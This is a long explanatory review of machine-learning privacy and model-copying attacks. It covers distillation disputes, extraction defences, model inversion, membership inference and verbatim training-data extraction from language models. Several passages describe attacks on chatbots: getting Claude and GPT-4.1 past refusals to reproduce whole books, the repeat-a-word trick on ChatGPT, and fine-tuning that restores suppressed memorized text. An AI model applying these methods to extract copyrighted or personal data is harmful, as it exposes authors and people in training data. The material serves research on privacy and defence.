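Distillation copies a model's skill but not its weights, so an American policy analyst quoted in Mint describes the technique wrongly when he says that China is "in effect, stealing the weights" of the best American models. According to the Reuters investigation, US officials made a narrower claim in July, when they warned Chinese regulators that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no commitments.

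Distillation is not illegal, according to Reuters, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' output to train competing models, so a customer who does this may be breaking a contract. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the alleged campaigns relied on resellers and false accounts. If the allegations are true, the deception is the clearest wrong, and it would be wrong whether or not anyone owns a model's answers. Computer Weekly reports that the accusers themselves face widespread accusations of training their models on other people's work without permission.

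Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice was widespread in industry, but this doesn't establish how much it contributed to the best Chinese models.

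### Defences against copying

The simplest defence is to return less information with each prediction. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, though it still worked far better than an attack without access to probabilities. Even when a simple model returned only the predicted class, an attacker could reach more than 99% agreement with it using 827 queries on average, about 20 times as many as when it returned probabilities.

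A chatbot's owner can't take this very far, because customers pay for the same answers that a distiller trains on. Other defences therefore detect suspicious questions, alter the answers, or mark them so that the owner can recognise a copy later. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten such defences. The model under attack had 72 billion parameters, and the attacker used 1,000 of its answers to train a model about a tenth of that size.

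Two of the three detectors tested for flagging suspicious questions caught every batch from an attack that generated its own follow-up questions. None of the three caught more than 5% of batches from an attack that used ordinary questions, most of them taken from real conversations. The two detectors that caught the first attack raised no false alarms, but the test included only four batches of non-attack traffic.

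Altering the model's answers had a similarly uneven effect. The most effective alteration lowered the copy's average accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when the attacker used follow-up questions and by 0.8 points with ordinary ones. In a third attack, the copy became slightly more accurate.

The watermarks did worse. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording of a model's answers, which another model trained on those answers should pick up. One detector reported equally overwhelming evidence of its watermark in a copy trained on marked answers and a copy trained on unmarked ones, so using it in a dispute would risk a false accusation. Another method looks for copies by comparing a suspect model's answers with the original's on 508 test questions. It gave its highest score to a model that was not a copy, though the same developer made that model and the original, which may explain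 the resemblance.

An attacker can also try to remove a watermark by rewording the answers before training on them. Translating the answers into French and back weakened what little signal one watermark had left, but also reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%.

These experiments were far smaller than the alleged campaigns. In a related test, Liu and colleagues found that a copy scored 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000. If the extra answers improved the copy so little, blocking them would have protected little of the original model's capability, so the results are better evidence about the detectors than about how much capability a defence would protect at full scale.

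Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports much greater success on the company's own service, where early evidence suggests that new measures cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* explains that these measures mainly protect the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, which distillers value most. Anthropic restricts how that reasoning can move between accounts, uses a classifier to block attempts to extract it, and bans or charges persistent offenders. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue.

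Distillers have had little time to adapt to these measures. The advisory recommends subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, but it reports that the campaigns already include quality checks meant to detect such countermeasures. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points to a method that is harder to block, in which a developer buys other people's conversations with a model without having to query it.

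### Preparing an attack on the copy

The owner of a spam filter or malware detector may be harmed more by how a thief uses a copy of the model than by the theft itself. Someone who has copied the two-feature film classifier can work out on paper that a review with one negative word needs two positive words to pass as positive, since $0.1 + 2(2.5) - 5.0 = 0.1$, just above zero. They can then submit a review that passes on the first try, so the owner sees no failed attempts.

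A copy gives a black-box attacker most of the advantages of white-box access. The attacker can calculate gradients on it and try as many altered inputs as they like on their own computer, where the trials can't trigger a detector of suspicious queries. With a good copy of the filter, Lowd and Meek's spammer could have tried out nearly all of the test messages without sending them to the real one. The copy has to classify borderline cases as the original does, so general accuracy on the task is not enough, but it need not be perfect, because attacks that work on one model often work on another.

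Copying a model first can also reduce the number of queries needed to attack the privacy of the people in its training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people, then reconstructed recognisable images of all 40 faces from the copy. Reconstructing the faces by querying the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries.

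## Medical and face-recognition models: finding out whose data was used

Tramèr and colleagues used model inversion to rebuild the faces from a copied model. This attack uses a model's answers to reconstruct information about the people in its training data. Membership inference is used only to determine whether a particular person's record was in that data. Both attacks matter most when an organisation publishes a model but keeps its training records private, as medical researchers often do.

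### Inferring a gene from a drug dose

Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent blood clots, but the right dose can be ten times higher for one patient than for another. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, account for part of the difference in dose. An international consortium therefore fitted a linear model that predicts the dose from these genes and factors such as age, height, weight, race and other medicines.

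Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, ran a model of this kind backwards. Their attacker has the model, knows a patient's stable dose and some background facts, and wants to know which variant of a gene the patient has. The attacker also knows how common each variant is and how far the model's predictions usually miss, which researchers often publish. For each possible variant $v$, the attacker runs the model and calculates

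$$\text{score}(v) = P(v) \times P(\text{actual dose} \mid \text{dose the model predicts for } v)$$

and then picks the variant with the highest score. If other facts are missing too, the attacker does this for every combination of possible values and adds up the scores for each variant.

The table shows a worked example with invented numbers. The patient takes 21 mg a week, and the model's predictions typically miss by 10 mg. The fit is 1 for a perfect prediction and falls along a bell curve as the prediction gets worse.

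| VKORC1 variant | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Fit with 21 mg | Share × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 40 mg | 0.16 | 0.06 | 10% |
| A/G | 34% | 30 mg | 0.67 | 0.23 | 39% |
| A/A | 30% | 20 mg | 1.00 | 0.30 | 51% |

Without the model, the best guess would be G/G, the commonest variant. With it, G/G becomes the least likely of the three.

In the real experiment, the researchers fitted the model to data from 2,644 patients. Guessing the most common VKORC1 variant for every patient was correct 36% of the time, while the attack was correct up to 58% of the time. A model built specifically to predict the variant was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, guessing the most common variant was correct 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the purpose-built model did better.

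### Rebuilding a face from a name

The warfarin attack tries every possible value, which is infeasible for a photograph with 10,304 pixels. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used the gradient instead. They attacked classifiers they had trained on seven black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. Given a new photograph, each classifier returns a probability for each name.

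The attacker chooses a name, starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the probability the model assigns to that name. The calculation is the same as in an evasion attack, except that the attacker has no original picture to stay close to.

For the simplest of three classifiers, the search took 1.4 seconds on average. The researchers showed the rebuilt faces to paid online workers, who had to pick the same person from five photographs or answer that the person was absent. The workers were right 75% of the time overall, and up to 87% of the time when the person was among the five. Guessing would have been right just under 20% of the time.

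The attack took 11 and 21 minutes on two more complex networks and produced blurred or faint faces. An attacker without access to the parameters can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and querying the model again. This method took about a minute on the simplest classifier, but the researchers estimated it would take 50 to 80 days on each of the others.

Accuracy doesn't protect a model in general, although the two networks that resisted better were also more accurate. *The Secret Revealer* describes a later attack that uses public images to learn what faces look like and then searches only among plausible ones. Against an advanced face-recognition model, it identified people about 75% better than earlier attacks did. The paper also proves that models with more predictive power are more vulnerable to inversion, because both properties come from a strong link between a person's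 features and their label.

Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding the probabilities to the nearest 0.05 stopped their black-box attack from producing a recognisable face. Researchers have since bypassed this defence by rebuilding faces using only the predicted name, without the probabilities.

### A fact about one person or about everyone

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, questioned whether inversion exposes training data. If a model has learned that a visible trait goes with a genetic disease, anyone can infer something about the genes of a person with that trait, even someone whose records the developer never had. The developer can't prevent this by choosing different training data, because the link holds across the whole population. On this view, a successful inversion may only show that the model has learned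 something correct.

The objection accounts for most of the warfarin result. Fredrikson and colleagues also ran their attack on 853 patients whose records they had held back from training, and it was only 3 points less accurate on VKORC1 for them. So the attack would have kept about 19 of its 22-point gain over simple guessing even against someone who had never taken part. The other 3 points look like leakage from the training records. That gap is small, but it persisted on average across 100 other splits of the patients into training and test groups.

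The attack rebuilds a face by finding an image that the model strongly associates with a name, so it does not recover any of the training photographs. It still exposes the person whose photographs were used, because each class in this experiment contained only one person, and an image typical of the class resembles that person. If the class were "smokers", the result would be a generic face, which would harm nobody.

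The objection applies least to a less famous experiment in the 2015 paper. It used decision trees, which classify through a series of simple tests, from a commercial marketplace. One tree could be used to infer whether a survey respondent had admitted to cheating on a partner. The published trees included the number of respondents in the training data who had followed each path. An attack that used those counts never wrongly identified anyone in the training data as having admitted to cheating, but its precision was far lower for people outside the data. If the attack had relied only on facts about the population, it would have worked equally well on both groups.

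In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) made a stricter comparison, testing earlier inversion attacks against imputation, the long-standing statistical practice of filling in missing values from patterns in other records. The attacks did no better than imputation by someone with similar population data but no access to the model. Several did worse than always guessing the most common value.

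Access to the model helped the attacker much more when the attacker had little other data. In one test on Texas hospital records, the attacker picked the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 other records to learn from, imputation was correct for 62% of the patients it picked, and an attack that could read the model's parameters was correct for 64%. With only 50 records, imputation fell to 24%, while the attack was still correct for 50%, because the model in effect gave the attacker information about the population that the 50 records lacked.

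An attacker can use that knowledge equally well against patients who were not in the training data, so refusing to take part wouldn't have protected anyone. Jayaraman and Evans still regard it as a privacy risk, because the attacker learns something about a person and could not have learned it without the model. This seems right, but the harm is different from leaking a record and needs a different remedy.

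### Testing whether a record was used

Membership inference avoids this ambiguity because it measures what a model reveals about its training records beyond what it reveals about everyone else. Revealing that a person's record was used can itself be damaging. If someone shows that a patient's record helped train a model of a particular disease, they have probably learned that the patient has the disease.

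The attack works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. An outsider doesn't know how much more confident, so Shokri and colleagues trained substitutes, called shadow models, to imitate the target. The attacker collects or generates data similar to the target's and trains each shadow model on part of it. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can label its predictions on those records "in" and its predictions on other records "out". They then train a classifier to tell the two kinds of prediction apart and apply it to the target's prediction on the record in question.

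The attack worked on commercial services whose algorithms the researchers didn't know. Against models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's typical accuracy was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on Google's service was still 90% when the attacker had no real data and generated all the shadow models' records by querying the target. On hospital discharge records from Texas, accuracy was above 70%.

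Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, noticed that such attacks overlook how much records differ. Any decent model is confident about a clear photograph of a truck, whether or not it has trained on that photograph. Their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, therefore compares each record only with itself. The attacker trains many models, half of them with the record and half without it, and notes the probability $p$ that each gives to the right answer. They convert it to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the same conversion that recovers the score of the film-review classifier, because the results then roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker finds the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each group of models and calculates

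$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

where $\phi$ now comes from the target model and $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at that point. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the target trained on the record.

Suppose models trained with a record have an average $\phi$ of 4 (a probability of 98%), models trained without it have an average of 1 (73%), and the standard deviation is 1 in both groups. If the target gives the right answer a probability of 97%, $\phi$ is 3.48 and the ratio is about 19. For an easier record, the two averages might be 4.2 and 4.0. The same 97% then gives a ratio of about 0.9, which is no evidence of membership. An attack that used only the target's confidence would treat the two records alike.

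### Why average accuracy misleads

Whether a ratio of 19 is conclusive depends on who the candidates are. If only one candidate in 1,000 was in the training data, a ratio of 19 raises the probability of membership from 0.1% to about 2%. An attacker who wants to name individuals needs a method that hardly ever raises a false alarm.

Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right about each user 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes one person in 1,000, while the second is useless to an attacker.

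The simplest attack assumes that records with a low loss were in the training data. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, it was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% had been used in training. It correctly classified all of the 1% with the highest loss as unused, so it could establish with confidence only that an image had not been used.

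The researchers therefore recommend fixing the false-alarm rate at a low level, such as 0.1% of non-members, and counting how many members the attack still identifies.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: average accuracy | CIFAR-10: members caught | CIFAR-100: average accuracy | CIFAR-100: members caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
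| Outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The third attack makes confident guesses only about images that are unlike the rest. It had the worst average accuracy of the four, yet it identified more members than either of the first two.

### Membership claims about language models

Authors who suspect that a company trained a language model on their books would like a reliable way to test whether it did, and several published attacks seemed to provide one. Researchers often measured such attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a randomly chosen member of the training data above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the published attacks reportedly scored about 0.8.

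Many of those tests had a basic flaw. Researchers seldom know exactly what a language model was trained on, so they treated documents from before its training cut-off as members and newer documents as non-members. The two groups differ in topic and style, and a program can often tell them apart by those differences alone. Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers with no access to the language model beat the published attacks on several of these tests.

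*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a strong attack works under fair conditions. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters, drawing members and non-members at random from the same collection of web text. They attacked each target with LiRA, using 128 comparison models. When the target trained on its data once, as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size and was 0.553 for the largest model. Repeated training on the same data made the attack more accurate, and its AUC against one model rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

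For many documents, the attack's answer could change if the researchers retrained the target with the data in a different order. In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 documents that LiRA was most confident about had been in the training data. Half of all the candidates were members, so the attack did much better than guessing, but it is far too unreliable to support an accusation. The researchers also couldn't get the model to reproduce any of the 713 with a meaningful probability, so membership inference and verbatim extraction seem to detect different things.

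*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) reported a cleaner experiment on a real model. The Allen Institute for AI has published OLMo 2, a language model with 1 billion parameters, along with its training data and the order in which the model received it. The researchers repeated a late stage of training that covers 50 billion tokens. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. The institute's own run, which otherwise used the same data, showed what the model would have been like without the added documents.

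Most of the results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and inserted only once. Training on a document slightly raised the probability the model gave its text, and in 85.4% of pairs this effect was larger for the inserted document than for its partner. But the effect varied so much between documents that it rarely identified an individual one. With the institute's run for comparison, the AUC was 0.767, and the main test detected only 3.8% of the documents in the training data at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If someone screened 100,000 documents, 200 of which were in the training data, the test would flag about 8 of the 200 and about 1,000 of the others.

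With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The share of scientific papers caught rose with repetition, from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, although there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher levels.

Evidence about a whole collection adds up much faster. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set of documents, with a 5% risk of a false positive. The comparison documents must be of the same kind, because adding thousands of scientific papers to the training data also raised the probability that the model assigned to other scientific papers. When the researchers compared 13 papers that the model had never seen with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly concluded more than 99.9% of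 the time that the papers had been in the training data. A publisher would therefore need similar documents known to be outside the training data, which may be hard to find for anything already online.

The attacker also needs a nearly identical model that was not trained on the documents. A model from a second run by the institute, which used the same data in a different order, worked almost as well as the exact comparison model. With only the published model from before this stage of training, the test needed 87 pairs instead of 13. Attacks with no comparison model had an AUC of at most 0.566. When a commercial model's training data is secret, outsiders usually have only an earlier version for comparison, or no comparison model.

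### Patient records in medical foundation models

Hospitals and researchers have begun to train foundation models on electronic health records. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of whether such models memorize individual patients instead of learning general medical patterns. The researchers designed tests in which an attacker who already knows something about a patient, such as their demographic details or laboratory results, tries to get the model to reveal more.

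Starting from what the attacker knows makes the tests more realistic, because an attacker who needs most of a patient's chart to carry out an attack learns little from it. The tests also separate harmless disclosures from serious ones. The MIT team considered it less risky for a model to reveal a patient's age or gender than a diagnosis related to HIV or substance use.

Patients with rare conditions may be the most exposed, even when the hospital has removed names and other identifying details from the records. A model may have only a handful of records for a rare illness, compared with thousands for a common one, so each record may have an outsized effect on the model, as unusual examples did in the experiments with images.

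### How worrying the attacks are

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that these attacks are much less dangerous in practice than the research literature suggests. He says that EU regulation treats publishing a model as about as risky as publishing its training data, and that this pushes developers towards defences that make their models worse.

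In his main argument, Alice wants to know whether a model was trained on her neighbour Neil's record. She knows a few facts about him, such as his age and job. Even if she finds that a matching record was in the training data, it may belong to somebody else with the same age and job, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. She could rule this out only if the data covered the whole population, in which case she would already know that Neil was in it. She could still learn his income, but only if all the matching people have similar incomes.

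This argument is good when the attacker knows very little, but Shokri and colleagues assume an attacker who has the complete record, and a long medical record is unlikely to match anyone else's. An attacker also does not always need certainty, since an insurer could refuse a customer based on a probability. Domingo-Ferrer also accepts that membership reveals a diagnosis if everyone in the training data has the same disease. Medical data is often like this. Everyone in the warfarin data, for example, had been prescribed warfarin.

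He adds that none of the many membership attacks he and his colleagues reviewed is both reliable and practical to compute against a target that is competitively accurate and not overfitted (much better on its training data than on new data). LiRA comes closer to doing so than this suggests. Its CIFAR-10 target was 92% accurate on new images, and the researchers had trained it with the usual precautions against overfitting. Each comparison model took six minutes to train, so all 256 would take about 26 hours on one machine, and the attacker can reuse them for every record.

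That target was still well behind the best ordinary CIFAR-10 models, and it was somewhat overfitted, since it classified all of its training images correctly. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also links overfitting to LiRA's success, which it finds is closely related to the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. A developer can monitor that ratio without running an attack. But a hospital may not be able to keep it low. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) points out that models trained on small groups of patients often memorize a lot.

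His case is strongest for the pretraining of language models. He cites a study in which attacks on pretraining data barely beat guessing, and experiments on OLMo 2 gave mostly similar results for documents used only once in training. But the study he cites also found that language models were far more vulnerable after fine-tuning, which is when a company or hospital would usually add its own records.

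Domingo-Ferrer also doubts that attackers can reconstruct whole records. He compares testing every possible record to guessing a cryptographic key, which is infeasible once the record contains 64 bits of information or more. This applies to blind guessing, but the attack on the face classifier followed the gradient and needed only a few steps to find a likeness among far more possible images. His stronger objection is that an attacker who has never seen the training data can't easily tell whether a plausible reconstruction is correct. The workers in the face experiment could recognise people only because the researchers gave them real photographs for comparison.

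He concludes that developers may often not need defences that greatly reduce accuracy, such as differential privacy, which puts a provable limit on what a model reveals about any one record. That is reasonable for a document that a large language model has trained on only once, but risky for a small medical dataset, because a low average attack success rate can conceal a few patients with rare conditions whom an attacker could identify with confidence.

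## Language models that reproduce their training text

Membership inference can at best establish that a text was in the training data, but a language model sometimes outputs the text itself. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often confuse. Memorization means that the model's parameters encode a piece of the training data, and extraction means that the model reproduces that piece in its output. A text can be extracted only if the model has memorized it, but a model can memorize a text that nobody manages to extract.

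### The 50-token test

The usual test uses a passage of 100 consecutive tokens, or about 75 words, from a document in the training data. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens, generates 50 more by taking the most likely token each time, and checks whether they match the rest of the passage exactly. Most researchers don't accept a match shorter than 50 tokens as evidence, because it could easily be a coincidence.

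*How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from *The Great Gatsby* to show how strict the test is. The most likely continuation from Llama 1 13B, an open model made by Meta, differed from the book only in ending with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so the model failed. Yet it gave the book's exact text a probability of 14.3%, barely less than the 14.8% for the version with the ellipsis.

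Many researchers count near-verbatim matches as reproduced text, or calculate the probability that the model would produce the exact passage. That probability also indicates how easy the passage is to extract. A passage with a probability of 0.5 should turn up after about two attempts, and one with a probability of 0.002 after about 500.

### The first extractions

In 2021 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that an outsider could extract training text without knowing what to look for. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate 600,000 samples. Most of these were not copied from the training text, so the researchers looked for samples that were much more predictable to GPT-2 than to a smaller model or an ordinary compression program. Of the 1,800 samples they selected and checked, 604 contained text from the training data, including some people's names and contact details.

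Chatbots are harder to test because developers train them to answer questions instead of continuing whatever text they receive. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it produced other text, some of it copied from the training data. They extracted more than 10,000 different passages for about $200. OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of web text. The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters.

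### Repetition, size and duplicates

Each time a passage comes up in training, gradient descent raises the probability of the same tokens in the same order, so models reproduce repeated passages much more often. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generated passages occurring ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as passages occurring once.

Larger models also memorize more. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, summarize earlier findings that memorization grows with the logarithm of both model size and the number of times a text appears in the training data. Each tenfold increase in either therefore adds roughly the same amount. Prompting the model with a longer opening from the original document also makes extraction more likely.

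The obvious remedy is to remove duplicates from the training data. Web collections contain many of them, and Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection. In their 2022 paper, models trained on a deduplicated collection produced memorized text about a tenth as often as models trained on the original and were just as accurate, which is unusual for a privacy measure. But deduplication doesn't guarantee that a model won't memorize a particular document. A famous book, for example, will still appear in many editions, excerpts and quotations that a search for exact copies misses.

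### Harry Potter from four commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial models would reproduce whole books despite their safeguards. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, and chose mainly books that an open model was already known to have memorized.

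The researchers gave each model the beginning of a book, usually part of the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. If it reproduced at least 60% of the next few words in one unbroken run, they kept asking it to go on, without supplying any more of the book, until it refused, it reached an ending or they hit their request limit. Gemini and Grok complied at once, but the researchers first had to get Claude and GPT-4.1 past refusals.

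To score the results, a program found runs of words that appeared in the same order in both the book and the output. It joined runs separated by at most two words and discarded anything shorter than 20 words. It then joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discarded anything shorter than 100. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words left, divided by the number of words in the book:

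$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{\text{matching words in passages of at least 100 words}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

This measure is cautious. A model might get no credit for reproducing a chapter out of order, and would get none for retelling the story in its own words. GPT-4.1's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was 0%, even though it continued the book with the right characters and a similar plot.

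The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1's 4.0% comes to about 3,200 words. It refused to continue after the first chapter, so its score probably reflects the refusal more than what it had memorized. The researchers used different settings for each model and reported the run that worked best, so the table isn't a ranking of the models.

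Harry Potter was also an extreme case. The researchers tried 13 books, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude reproduced at least 94% of each of four books: the Harry Potter book, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The last two are out of copyright in the United States. No model reproduced any of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, beyond the opening.

As a control, Ahmed and colleagues used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting the models' training data. All four models failed at the first step. This is reassuring, but one control book isn't enough to measure how often the procedure would give false positives. The length of the passages is better evidence, because no model could guess 6,000 words of a novel in the right order.

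The researchers told the four companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### Fine-tuning on one author, extracting another

Further training may bring back memorized text that a model's refusals hide. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They fine-tuned each model to expand a plot summary into a passage in a named author's style, a plausible task for a writing assistant. They then gave the fine-tuned models summaries of passages from other books.

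In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned language models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on books by 32 other authors. The models reproduced long passages from many of these books, and the longest unbroken run in the study exceeded 460 words. Since Murakami's novels don't contain those passages, the models must have learned them before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had a similar effect in a comparison that used only one book, *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on simple computer-generated stories had much less effect, perhaps because the models had not seen those stories before.

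In one experiment, Llama 3.1 405B could produce up to 2,680 consecutive words of a book before it was trained to follow instructions. That training suppressed most of this ability, but fine-tuning the model on Murakami's writing brought much of it back. Teaching a model to refuse therefore seems to leave the text in its parameters.

The study's best-known figure, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues had each model write 100 versions of every passage, and counted a word of the book as covered if it fell within a matching run of at least five words in any version. Coverage averaged 48.5% for the books by other authors, but 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. By the usual standard, which counts only runs of 50 words or more, the models reproduced roughly 3% of an average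 book. There were large exceptions, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where runs that long from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of the book.

Cooper, who also worked on the Harry Potter study, accepts the long passages as genuine but considers the coverage figures invalid. Five words can match by chance or because the prompt supplied them. Suppose a novel contains the words "left the lamp on the kitchen table", and the summary says that Anna leaves a lamp in the kitchen, on the table. A good writer could produce those seven words from the summary without having read the novel. Liu and colleagues discounted any run of five words that also appeared in the summary, but the novel's phrase and the summary share no such run in this example.

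Cooper also objects that nobody could use the result as a substitute for the book. The covered words are scattered through 100 times as much text as the book contains, and writing the summaries and finding the matching fragments both require a copy of the book. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book.

A revised version of the paper includes a partial answer. When Liu and colleagues compared books with text the models had written for unrelated books, average coverage was only 11.1%, so chance alone doesn't explain 48.5%. But the true baseline is probably higher, because those prompts summarised a different book and couldn't have revealed the right names and events. They also found that summaries with more of a passage's wording did not lead to longer matches. This supports the evidence from the long passages, which Cooper doesn't dispute,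 but leaves the five-word runs in doubt. Cooper asks for a test that repeats the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

Liu and colleagues also used the long passages to investigate whether the models learned from complete books or from excerpts on websites. About 90% of the passages over 150 words had no exact match in two very large collections of web text. When the researchers ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, the share without a match fell to about 13%. The web could therefore account for more of the memorization than the first figure suggests. A deduplication program that removed only exact duplicates might also miss many copies.

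### DNA sequences

Models trained on DNA can also memorize their training data. Evo 2 continues a DNA sequence one base (one letter of the genetic code) at a time, much as a language model continues text. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it 300 or 500 bases from a virus that infects bacteria or from a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found mostly in bacteria. They generated up to 30 continuations of 5,000 bases each and looked for groups of nearly identical ones, because a model that keeps producing the same sequence may have memorized it.

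They found 888 such groups. In 85 of them (9.6%), at least one continuation closely matched 500 or more bases of a sequence in the training data. But related organisms share long stretches of DNA, and some sequences are repetitive, so a match can occur even if the model did not memorize that particular record. After removing repetitive sequences and those that matched several records, the researchers had 22 cases left. They then excluded cases in which the collection that supplied the prompts contained a nearly identical sequence, which left 11 cases when the threshold was 99% identity and four when it was 98%. Those four came from two places in the training data.

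The attack recovered some long sequences, but far fewer than the first count implied. The Evo 2 training data is public, and these experiments involved no patients' genomes. A model trained on private genomes would raise a more serious concern, and a tester would have the same difficulty telling memorization from similarity between related sequences.

### Comparing with text the model cannot have seen

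A language model can predict a lot of ordinary text that it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a general standard for claiming that a model memorized a passage. A researcher should show that the model is more likely to produce the passage than similar passages that cannot have been in the training data.

A deliberately flawed extraction attack asks a model to repeat a passage supplied in the prompt. The model repeated 70.1% of passages from its training data, which might look like a high extraction rate. But it also repeated 70.6% of passages written after its training had ended, so it could not have memorized them. Comparing the two rates reveals the problem even if the researcher hasn't noticed that the prompt contains the answer.

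In the full version of the test, the researcher collects $N$ control passages $W_1, \ldots, W_N$ that resemble the suspected passage $s$ but are too recent for the model to have seen. Every passage goes through the same procedure and receives a score, such as the probability that the model produces it. The conformal p-value is

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}}{N+1}$$

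where $\#$ means "the number of". With 99 controls, one of which scores at least as high as the suspected passage, the p-value is $(1+1)/100 = 0.02$. If the researcher will accept a false-positive rate of 1%, this passage doesn't qualify. It would have to beat all 99 controls, which would give a p-value of 0.01.

If the model never saw the suspected passage, and the passage is otherwise like the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first and producing a false positive. Lowering that rate requires more controls. As with the membership tests on OLMo 2, the result's reliability depends on how closely the controls match the suspected passage.

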